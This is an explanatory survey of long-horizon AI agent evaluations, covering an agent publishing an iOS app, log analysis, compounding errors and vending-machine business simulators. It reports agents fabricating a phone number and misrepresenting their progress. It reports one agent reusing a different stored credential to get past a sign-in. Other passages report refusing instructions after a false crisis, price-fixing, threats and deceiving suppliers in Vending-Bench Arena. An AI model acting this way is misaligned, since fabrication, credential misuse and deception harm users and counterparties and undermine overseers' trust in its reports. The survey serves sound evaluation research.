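The team stepped in five times. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive windows, such as the one for approving a two-factor sign-in, so a person had to handle those. The team also restarted OpenClaw after it crashed and gave the human approval that Apple requires for the app's release. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the five interventions to Apple or to faulty infrastructure, though they acknowledge that classifying the crash this way was a judgement call.

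Only one intervention reflected a limitation of the agent. While monitoring the review, it couldn't find the login details the team had already given it, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory for them, then found a different key to Apple's system, still stored in the expected place, and used that to continue without signing in.

Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory management problem rather than a gap in capability, since the agent could authenticate itself once it had the key. That is a fair description of its ability to get through Apple's sign-in, but less fair as a description of its ability to manage a job for ten days, because keeping track of what it has and where it put it is a large part of such a job.

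The four other interventions reveal little about the agent's skill, but they matter to someone who wants to know whether thousands of apps could appear without human help, since a spammer would still need a person to approve sign-ins and releases.

### What a pass or fail would have hidden

A verdict of pass or fail would have left out most of what the team learned. The agent passed by the team's main criterion, but the same run would have failed under the usual benchmark rule, which allows no human help, because the agent could not get past Apple's security windows alone.

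Kapoor and colleagues found the invented phone number only by going through the logs. Apple approved the app despite the false number, so the outcome alone would not have revealed it. The researchers note that an agent that sometimes asks and sometimes makes things up is hard to supervise, because it's difficult to predict which it will do.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. Nearly all of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. Checking every 5 minutes for 10 days meant almost 2,900 checks, compared with 480 at the default interval. Anyone who divided the total cost by the number of apps would conclude that an agent needs $1,000 to publish an app, which is far too high for someone who sets a longer interval.

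Partway through the wait, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by passing the checks to subagents (helper agents that don't need the whole history of the job) and keeping shorter daily notes. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400. Nobody had asked the agent to economise, and a score based on publication would have been the same without the saving.

The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the store page had obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval is a low bar for quality. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment couldn't test how the agent would have handled a rejection, one of the harder parts of the process the team had set out to study.

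Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the agent had come very close to automating the whole task. They told Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing. A spammer would need to set up the agent only once and could then submit any number of apps. Apple's reviews already showed signs of slowing, possibly because more developers were using coding agents, though the number of apps reaching the store was still well below its 2016 peak.

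A single successful run can support a warning like this, because the warning depends only on the task being possible. One run can't show how often the agent would succeed, and most evaluations of this kind have the same limit.

### Watching while it runs

Someone who runs a benchmark in a sandbox can read the logs at any time. An agent on the open internet can send a false form or an unwanted email to a real person, and reading the logs afterwards can't undo that. In the AI Village, for example, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

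Kapoor and colleagues kept their agent inside a virtual machine and checked on it once a day, mainly to make sure it hadn't stalled. Apple's rule about human approval gave them a last chance to stop a bad release. None of these safeguards caught the invented phone number. The agent had completed Apple's forms within the first hour, so a daily check would have come too late even if the person checking had been looking for such details.

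They now recommend a second agent that reviews the first one's actions as they happen and flags anything strange. That would be quick enough, but the second agent would have to recognise the problem. A plausible phone number in a phone number field wouldn't look strange unless the agent checked where the number came from.

### Reading the logs

The log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, or about two and a half years of full-time work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the same group's second experiment, in which agents were given two research questions from unpublished papers. It took the team over a hundred hours to go through the logs.

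Evaluators therefore use language models to do much of the reading. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes the instructions for one such model. The model receives the task, the complete log of an agent's attempt, facts computed from the log by ordinary software, the approach the task's designers had in mind, and the files the agent left behind. It must read all of this before filling in a fixed set of fields. Some of the scoring information comes from the agent's own account of its work, and the model must check the claims in that account against the log.

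This precaution matters because agents sometimes misrepresent their own progress, and a reader who trusts an agent's summary will repeat its mistakes. But telling a model to read carefully doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn that the tools for reading logs are fallible and need to be evaluated too. They mention the investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

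People can check an automatic reader by repeating a sample of its work. For *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in a prebuilt company environment, experts reviewed 240 results without knowing which model had produced them or the automatic grader's verdicts. This kind of review can show how often the grader is wrong about the things it checks, but it is less useful for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, such as a made-up phone number.

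Some questions can't be answered from the log. *WorkWorlds* also reports 38 labels that remained "unknown". In 12 cases a tool's output was missing, and in another 12 it was unclear which source the material matched. Seven more involved a kind of log that the method couldn't handle, and six involved a log that was cut short. Chen and colleagues point out a further problem for outside evaluators, which is that leading developers now release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. If a summary leaves out a moment when the agent considered cheating, evaluators can't discover it by reading the log.

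Evaluators have to interpret even a complete log. The testing company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft, a game about building and survival, for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, an exploding monster destroyed the bed that marked the agent's restart point and the chest that held its best equipment. Vals wrote that the model then "appeared defeated" and did little except farm potatoes for several hours. "Defeated" is an interpretation of the recorded behaviour. The agent might instead have lost track of its goal, or decided to secure its food supply before trying again. Each explanation would need a different fix, so an evaluator should look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as what the agent wrote about its plans during the run.

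Log analysis is much better at showing that something happened than at showing that it didn't. One invented phone number in the log proves that the agent made something up, but if readers find no other inventions, there may have been none or the readers may have missed them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own run, and they released the full logs so that other people could check them.

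### Reporting the result

Published logs let outsiders check whether the evaluators described the run correctly and ask questions that the evaluators didn't think of. They don't make the experiment repeatable, because Apple's reviewers may behave differently next time and the internet keeps changing. A later agent might find a published account of the same task and follow it, which would make its success hard to compare with an earlier agent's.

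Kapoor and colleagues want reports to state what the evaluation was meant to measure, when and why people intervened, and what it cost. Almost all the earlier open-world evaluations they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear target, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside ability. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to task difficulty.

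The cost of a failed run also matters, because readers need to know whether the agent was still making progress when the budget ran out. Kapoor and colleagues also want evaluators to report success rates for a given budget where possible, so that readers don't mistake one good run for typical performance.

Many reports also come only from the people who ran the experiment. For instance, an OpenAI employee had the company's GPT-5.3 Codex model work on a design tool for 25 hours. The model wrote 35,000 lines of code, and his report describes how well it planned and checked its work. But the report contains little analysis of what the finished tool could do, and nobody independent evaluated the tool, so readers can't tell whether it was any good.

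## Why success falls as tasks get longer

AI agents succeed less often at long tasks than at short ones. METR's time horizon relies on this pattern, but the pattern doesn't explain why agents fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible causes, which often occur together.

The simplest explanation is error compounding. A long task has more steps, so the agent has more chances to fail even if every step is as easy as those in a short task. Long tasks may also contain harder steps, such as fixing a bug whose symptoms appear far from its source. An agent's earlier work can also make its later work harder, which is called history dependence. For example, a careless edit may break code that the agent needs later, or error messages may pile up until the agent overlooks an instruction. When the harm comes from the growing amount of text the model has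 to read, people often call it context rot.

Each cause needs a different fix. For example, clearing the agent's history partway through a task would help only if that history was causing the failures.

A task's length also doesn't show how much its steps depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated files is a lot of work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Changing how a program stores its data may take only four stages, but each depends on the one before. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count the actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for buying wireless headphones for under $200. If an agent takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them, the task's length is still eight.

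### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which success falls below some threshold s, take logarithms:

pⁿ < s

n log p < log s

n > log s / log p

The inequality changes direction in the last line because log p is negative. The table gives the shortest task on which success falls below each threshold.

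| Success per step | Below 50% at | Below 80% at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 224 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the length of task that an agent can complete half the time doubles repeatedly, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its success rate per step then rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in per-step success than the last, so a short benchmark shows a slowdown while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

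By the same arithmetic, an agent can complete a 100-step task 99% of the time only if it makes no more than about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The model assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often recover. A coding agent can run its tests, see a failure and try again. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%, so better checking can help as much as making fewer mistakes.

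Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent finds some tasks easier than others. Suppose each task has two stages, and the agent always passes both stages of half the tasks but passes each stage of the other half 60% of the time. It will complete 68% of the tasks, which is more than the 64% suggested by its average success rate of 80% per stage.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a way to test whether compounding is enough to explain a low success rate. Evaluators divide a long task into stages and write a test for each one. They run the agent on each stage separately, starting with the earlier stages already complete, and multiply the success rates to predict the rate for the whole task. To check this prediction, they have the same agent, with the same scaffold, attempt the whole task in one run.

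If qᵢ is the success rate on stage i from its prepared starting point, the prediction is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The horizon residual, written Γ, compares this with the success rate that the evaluators observe:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In Peng and colleagues' example, a coding agent has to make four independent repairs, and it succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and compounding alone would explain a result at that level. If the agent actually completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

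Evaluators who record where full runs fail can divide the residual among the stages. Suppose the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third contributes the most, and its 0.6 means that agents that reach it succeed about 44% of the time instead of 80%. But a bad edit during the first repair could have caused the extra failures at the third.

A residual of zero means the prediction was right. A negative residual means the agent does better in the full run than predicted from its separate results. It might have become familiar with the code during the first repair, or noticed an earlier mistake and gone back to fix it.

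A positive residual isn't enough to identify the cause. The agent may have damaged the code, lost track of its goal or struggled with a long transcript. The evaluation could also be responsible. A prepared starting point can show the agent how to divide up the task, and an agent that attempts the stages separately may get more total time than one that attempts them all together.

SWE-Marathon tests agents on very long software projects. Some of its runs used compaction, in which a scaffold replaces old parts of the transcript with a summary. Peng and colleagues report that none of those 71 runs passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. This result is easy to misread because compaction could be either a cause of failure or a sign of it. It may have removed something the agents needed, but runs that are going badly also tend to produce a lot of text, which makes compaction more likely. To tell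 these explanations apart, evaluators would have to run the same tasks with and without compaction, keeping everything else the same.

Measuring the residual precisely also takes many runs. Suppose evaluators ran each of the four repairs and the full task 50 times. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula would give the residual of 1.41 a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3, so true success could be between a tenth and three-fifths of the prediction. About 90% of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, which also take the most resources to repeat.

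Peng and colleagues propose the measure but do not apply it to real agents, and they found no published study that carried out the whole procedure. Several studies have done part of it by comparing agents that start fresh with agents that must build on their own earlier work.

### Agents that inherit their own code

Low scores on long software projects are common. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has agents upgrade software packages through a series of releases, with each upgrade building on the agent's previous one. Agents met 44.8% of the requirements on average. That result is useful to someone who wants to give an agent this job, but without a comparison in which agents start each upgrade from clean code, we can't tell how much their earlier work contributed to the failures.

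*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups changes from the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each of which adds a coherent piece of functionality. It compares two versions of the test. In one, the agent starts every milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the other, it continues from the code it has written so far.

Scores were above 80% when agents attempted the milestones separately. The best score in the continuous version was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Harder steps can't explain most of the drop, because agents could do the milestones separately.

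Each of these scores is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the tests for new features that the agent makes pass. Precision is the share of the changes in test results that are improvements, so it falls whenever the agent breaks something that used to work. Because the scores aren't success rates, multiplying them together or calculating a residual from them would be a mistake.

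This makes the score fall sharply when an agent breaks even a small share of the tests for existing features. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new features and more than 6,000 for existing ones. An agent that passed all 17 new tests but broke 17 old ones would score about 68%, despite breaking fewer than 0.3% of the old tests. A stricter measure, the share of milestones on which every test passes, was at most 13.37% in the continuous version.

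Total recall kept growing almost steadily as the projects went on, while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new features but couldn't stop faults from accumulating in the old ones. An early fault could make tests fail at many later milestones.

Having worked on earlier milestones also helped agents in the middle of a project. They typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code. Towards the end they needed more turns, because they spent their time debugging. The newest models in the study are from early 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

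Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, ran a similar test on a smaller scale. Their results are easier to interpret because each bug counts as either fixed or not. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, almost all with three bugs per chain. Seven models first attempted each bug in code that already contained the developers' fixes for any earlier bugs in the chain. The models then worked through each chain on top of their own changes. On average, they fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they built on their own changes.

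The results for GPT-5.5 show where the difference arises:

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The later bugs were slightly easier than the first when the agent started from clean code, so their difficulty can't explain the fall in the second row. The two rows match on the first bug, as expected, because the agent has no earlier changes to build on.

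Jin and colleagues examined failures on the second and third bugs in one configuration. Of 663 failures, 318 were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from clean code. They attribute all 318 to the agent's earlier changes. This is probably a slight overcount, because an agent's results vary from run to run and some of those failures may have been due to chance.

Among failures that could be traced to a single file, cases where the agent had done too little earlier outnumbered cases where it had changed too much by about nine to one. In one chain, the developers' original fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. It later made the right change for another bug, but the test still failed because the code it depended on was missing.

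The agent may not have been at fault here. It did what was asked in the report, but passing the test required work that the report hadn't mentioned. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests have requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports, though they think this affects only a small portion of the failures. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, which belongs to the family of benchmarks these bugs come from.

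The difference is much smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when working from clean code and in 17.0% when building on their own changes. Treating 20% as the prediction and 17% as the observed result gives a horizon residual of only about 0.16.

The two sets of results are compatible because much of the damage occurred in chains that the agent had already failed. Agents that inherited their own changes fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains, and in most of those they fixed every bug. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect, because the tests for a later bug come from a version of the project in which the developers had already fixed the earlier ones. A single missed bug could therefore cause several failures in a row.

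Which figure matters depends on the job. The agent's history makes little difference to someone who needs every bug fixed, because the agent usually fails to do that even when it starts from clean code. But someone who leaves an agent to maintain a project, and benefits from each fix, loses more than a third of the fixes because of that history.

Context rot doesn't seem to be the main problem in ChainSWE. The 36.5% figure comes from agents that began a new conversation for each bug, with the existing code but not the old transcript. Agents that kept the transcript did about equally well, at 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8% with the transcript, which suggests that some models can benefit from a record of earlier work. Summarising the transcript when it got long made the losses worse, perhaps because the summaries left out something important.

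### Mistakes in the transcript

In a software project, an agent's history includes both the code and the text of its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the text matters. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or know any facts. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time.

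Even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Its success rate on individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas the pⁿ model assumes it stays constant. The scoring can't explain this decline, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

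Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The text might have become too long, or the mistakes in it might have led to more mistakes. To test these separately, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. This let them vary how many answers were wrong while keeping the length the same, and measure accuracy on turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with no errors in the transcript, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the transcript rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 with an error-free transcript, but they also did worse when the transcript contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue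 a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training through rewards may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their old answers on new turns, which could also explain the result. That explanation is less reassuring, because an agent in the middle of a project usually can't ignore its earlier work the way a model can ignore its old answers in a sum.

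Most leading agents now use models that reason in this way, so self-conditioning in its original form may not explain many of their failures. But Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic agent benchmarks, including a simulated shopping site. They say success on their own task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The experiment is strong evidence that a transcript's content can hurt performance independently of its length, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens in practice.

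Peng and colleagues describe similar evidence from a very different setting, an experiment in which models played repeated games that reward both cooperation and betrayal. After cooperation broke down, replacing the record of earlier rounds with an invented record of cooperation of the same length largely restored cooperation.

### Whether the kinds of failure change

If history matters more in longer tasks, agents should fail in different ways as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues looked for this in more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several short tasks.

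Success stayed fairly stable or declined slowly at first, and then fell sharply. The drop came almost immediately for websites and the robot, and later for operating systems and databases. If every step had the same chance p of success, the overall success rate pⁿ would instead fall most over the first few steps and then flatten out. This difference doesn't prove that history was responsible, because the added steps may have been harder than the original ones, and each extension could add more than one step.

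To classify the failures, Wang and colleagues used seven categories:

- The environment changes or the agent misreads its state.
- The agent misunderstands the instruction, or the instruction is unclear.
- The agent assumes something false without checking.
- It plans badly or chooses a wrong action.
- It ignores an earlier instruction that is still in the text it can see.
- It builds on an earlier mistake or keeps repeating it.
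- It loses information that no longer fits in its memory.

For example, one agent set a shopping site to show only new products and much later put a refurbished one in the basket. The instruction to buy new was still in its transcript, so a larger memory wouldn't have helped. Another agent lost figures it had read earlier while scrolling through a list of contributors to a software project, because they had dropped out of the transcript, which a larger memory might have prevented.

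Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but their chart of failure types splits failures by domain, not task length, so it can't show such a shift. They also define the last three failure categories as ones that rarely occur in short tasks, which makes some of the shift true by definition.

A language model assigned the categories. On 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.61 between two human experts. Even a reliable label only describes what went wrong in a run, not whether the run's length caused it. An agent that ignored an instruction after 200 steps might also have ignored it after five, and only a matched short run could rule that out.

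Partial scores can show how much of a task an agent completed before it failed. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which Peng and colleagues discuss, gives agents long command-line tasks and grades each subtask by a fixed rule. An agent that does most of the work before failing therefore scores higher than one that achieves nothing. A pass-or-fail test would give both zero, although the first might need only a little help to finish.

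### Goals without stages

All these comparisons require knowing in advance what the agent should have done by a certain point. Jin and colleagues could prepare clean code for the third bug because developers had already fixed the first two. To calculate Peng and colleagues' residual, evaluators must similarly prepare a test for every stage and starting points that fit together.

An open-ended goal often has no set stages that an evaluator can test separately. An agent that runs a shop for a year might sell tents or phone cases, so an evaluator can't prepare a "correct" shop for the start of June without deciding what the agent should have sold in the spring. It's also unclear what would count as passing a single month. An agent that loses money in March may have made a mistake, or it may have sensibly bought its summer stock early.

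Even when a task has stages, there may be several good ways to complete them. An agent may solve the first stage in a way that works but doesn't match the starting point the evaluator set for the second. For tasks that branch like this, Peng and colleagues suggest simulating how the agent moves between possible states instead of multiplying fixed success rates. They leave open whether the method will be useful outside coding and command-line work.

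In a simulated business, evaluators could still test for history dependence without defining any stages. They could save the state of the shop at the end of June and run the second half of the year many times from there. In half the runs the agent would keep its full transcript, and in the other half it would start with only the shop's accounts and a short handover note. Comparing the average final balances would show whether the transcript helped or hurt. It wouldn't show whether the agent had made good decisions before June, because both groups would start with the same shop.

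## Managing money and stock in simulated businesses

Business simulators score an agent on an open-ended goal by how much money it has when the simulation stops, so evaluators don't have to define the correct state of the shop at each stage. The agent starts with some money, pays daily costs, buys stock from suppliers, and sells it to customers whose demand it has to infer from its sales. Unlike a coding benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, a final balance has no maximum, so a balance of $5,000 means little without something to compare it with.

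Researchers have built many business simulators for testing AI agents since early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run vending machines, lists others that simulate an online store, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. YC-Bench simulates a startup whose clients follow fixed rules.

### From a vending machine to a score

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent searches the web for products and orders them by emailing wholesalers. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using what it can find about the real companies, and goods arrive a few days after an order. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

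The simulator uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, a language model generated a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a sensitivity to price. The simulator multiplies normal sales by factors for price, day of the week, month, weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine.

Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at its reference price of $2, and each 1% change in price moves sales 2% in the opposite direction. At $2, the agent makes $10 a day. At $2.50 it sells 5 and makes $7.50, and at $1.50 it sells 15 and also makes $7.50. The agent sees none of these numbers, so it has to try different prices and see how its sales and profit change. GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the one person who tried the task, but made less money because its prices were too low.

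The score is the agent's net worth, which adds its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it. Buying too much stock therefore doesn't directly lower the score. In the best run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

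The designers' other choices also affect the score. When Backlund and Petersson raised the daily fee to $5 for GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent often just waited for the next day.

### How agents lost track of the business

Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, o3-mini with $907, and seven other models with less than $600. The person, who had five hours and no prior knowledge of the task, finished with $844. This human baseline is weak because it comes from one attempt that covered only 67 simulated days.

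The averages don't show that some runs collapsed, usually in the same way. A supplier emails an expected delivery date. That morning, the agent assumes the goods have arrived and tells the second agent to put them in the machine. The goods don't arrive until later that day, so the second agent reports an error. The agent could solve the problem by waiting a few hours, but it treats the error as a crisis.

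In one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it had closed the business. When the simulator kept charging the $2 fee, the agent wrote to the FBI to report the fee as a cybercrime, and it refused every later instruction to continue. An o3-mini run made the same mistake about a delivery and later, for about 1,300 messages, described its actions in prose instead of calling its tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

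Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it reread an old email, inferred from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and resumed selling.

These failures are hard to see in the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest final net worth was $476, and at least one of its runs sold nothing, so an agent that never got the business going can appear to have made a small loss.

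Backlund and Petersson checked whether the amount of text caused the agents' failures. Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, plus any notes it looked up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after that window filled, by which time the text had stopped growing. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one.

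This is good evidence that growing text alone didn't cause the failures. It doesn't rule out lost information, because once the context window is full, adding new text removes old text. Earlier misreadings could also have led to later ones, as mistakes in a transcript led to more mistakes in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

### A year with dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version, also starts the agent with $500. It adds suppliers that try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Unsold stock no longer counts towards the score.

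Andon Labs averages five runs per model on its public leaderboard. It ran three newer models six times each for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Together the two sources give the leading results as of late September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
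| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The top balance has almost doubled since February, when Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Small differences in the table mean less. For example, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, and the leaderboard gives a margin of more than $1,000 either way for both.

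The usual reference point is $63,000 a year, which according to Epoch AI is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, not the result of a person running the simulated machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Epoch AI concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but that conclusion is too strong to rest on an estimate. RetailBench, which simulates 180 days in a supermarket, has a firmer reference point because it compares agents with a strategy that can use hidden information.

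A final balance also doesn't show why a model had a good or bad year. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs examined the runs to find out why (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

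Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning text, so the scaffold had to summarise old material more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. That is plausible, but the model also thinks more before it acts at "Max", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of forgetting. The result still shows that a low balance can come from a poor choice of settings as well as from a weak model.

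### Competing machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know that their rivals are AI agents but not which model runs which machine, because they use human pseudonyms.

Agents soon began to agree on prices, which is usually illegal in real markets. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal to coordinate and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices.

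Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices; Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It still finished behind both other models.

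In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more occasions to propose a deal. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

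The agents also broke their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals in July's runs and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that figure is its score from the version without competitors.

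Andon Labs found no collusion in September's four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. But all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

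It is uncertain how the same models would treat real suppliers. Both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason not to pay customers what it owed them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar caveat about Opus 5, which invented rival bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. An agent running a physical shop, as in Anthropic's Project Vend, has less reason to think its customers are simulated.

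### Time, memory and cash in E-Commerce Bench

A language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so their prices can vary from run to run and a persuasive lie might lower them. Fan and colleagues designed E-Commerce Bench, published in August 2026, to avoid this. It simulates a larger business than a vending machine, with 6,886 products, 576 suppliers and up to four stores open at once.

Time is scarce because gathering information uses up the working day. Checking the bank balance, the warehouse or a store's status takes 10 minutes, so an agent that does all three every morning spends more than 18 of its 365 working days on them.

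The agent's memory is also limited. The scaffold deleted old history 1,495 times over the 90 runs, freeing about 60,000 tokens each time, and only the agent's 20 notes were protected from deletion.

Demand again starts from a normal level of sales, which the simulator multiplies by factors for price, weekends, promotions, the season, events such as storms, and the store's reputation. It then limits how much of each kind of product customers will buy in a day. For one accessory on a promotion Saturday, the factors alone would have given 128 sales, but the limits reduced them to 9. Because similar products share a limit, an agent that adds more of them mostly takes sales from products it already stocks.

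Fixed rules also decide what suppliers charge. The language model only puts these decisions into words, and the simulator rejects any deal at a price the rules haven't approved. For example, a supplier called Ridge Express offers a product at ¥149.81, when the market price is ¥199.75 and the supplier's hidden minimum is ¥101.27. If the agent raises its offers quickly, the supplier concedes less. Lying about a rival's quote doesn't help, because the rules respond only to the offers.

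About a quarter of suppliers are fraudulent. Some inflate the price or try to charge a membership fee. Others agree to a normal price but deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or send defective ones that customers return.

A business can sell at a profit and still go bankrupt, because the agent pays for stock at once but the platform holds the revenue for nine days after an order ships. The money then goes into a separate wallet, and the agent has to transfer it to the bank before spending it. In Fan and colleagues' example, an order of 40 accessories costs ¥2,447 on the first day and brings in no cash until day 16. The business goes bankrupt after ten days in a row with a negative bank balance.

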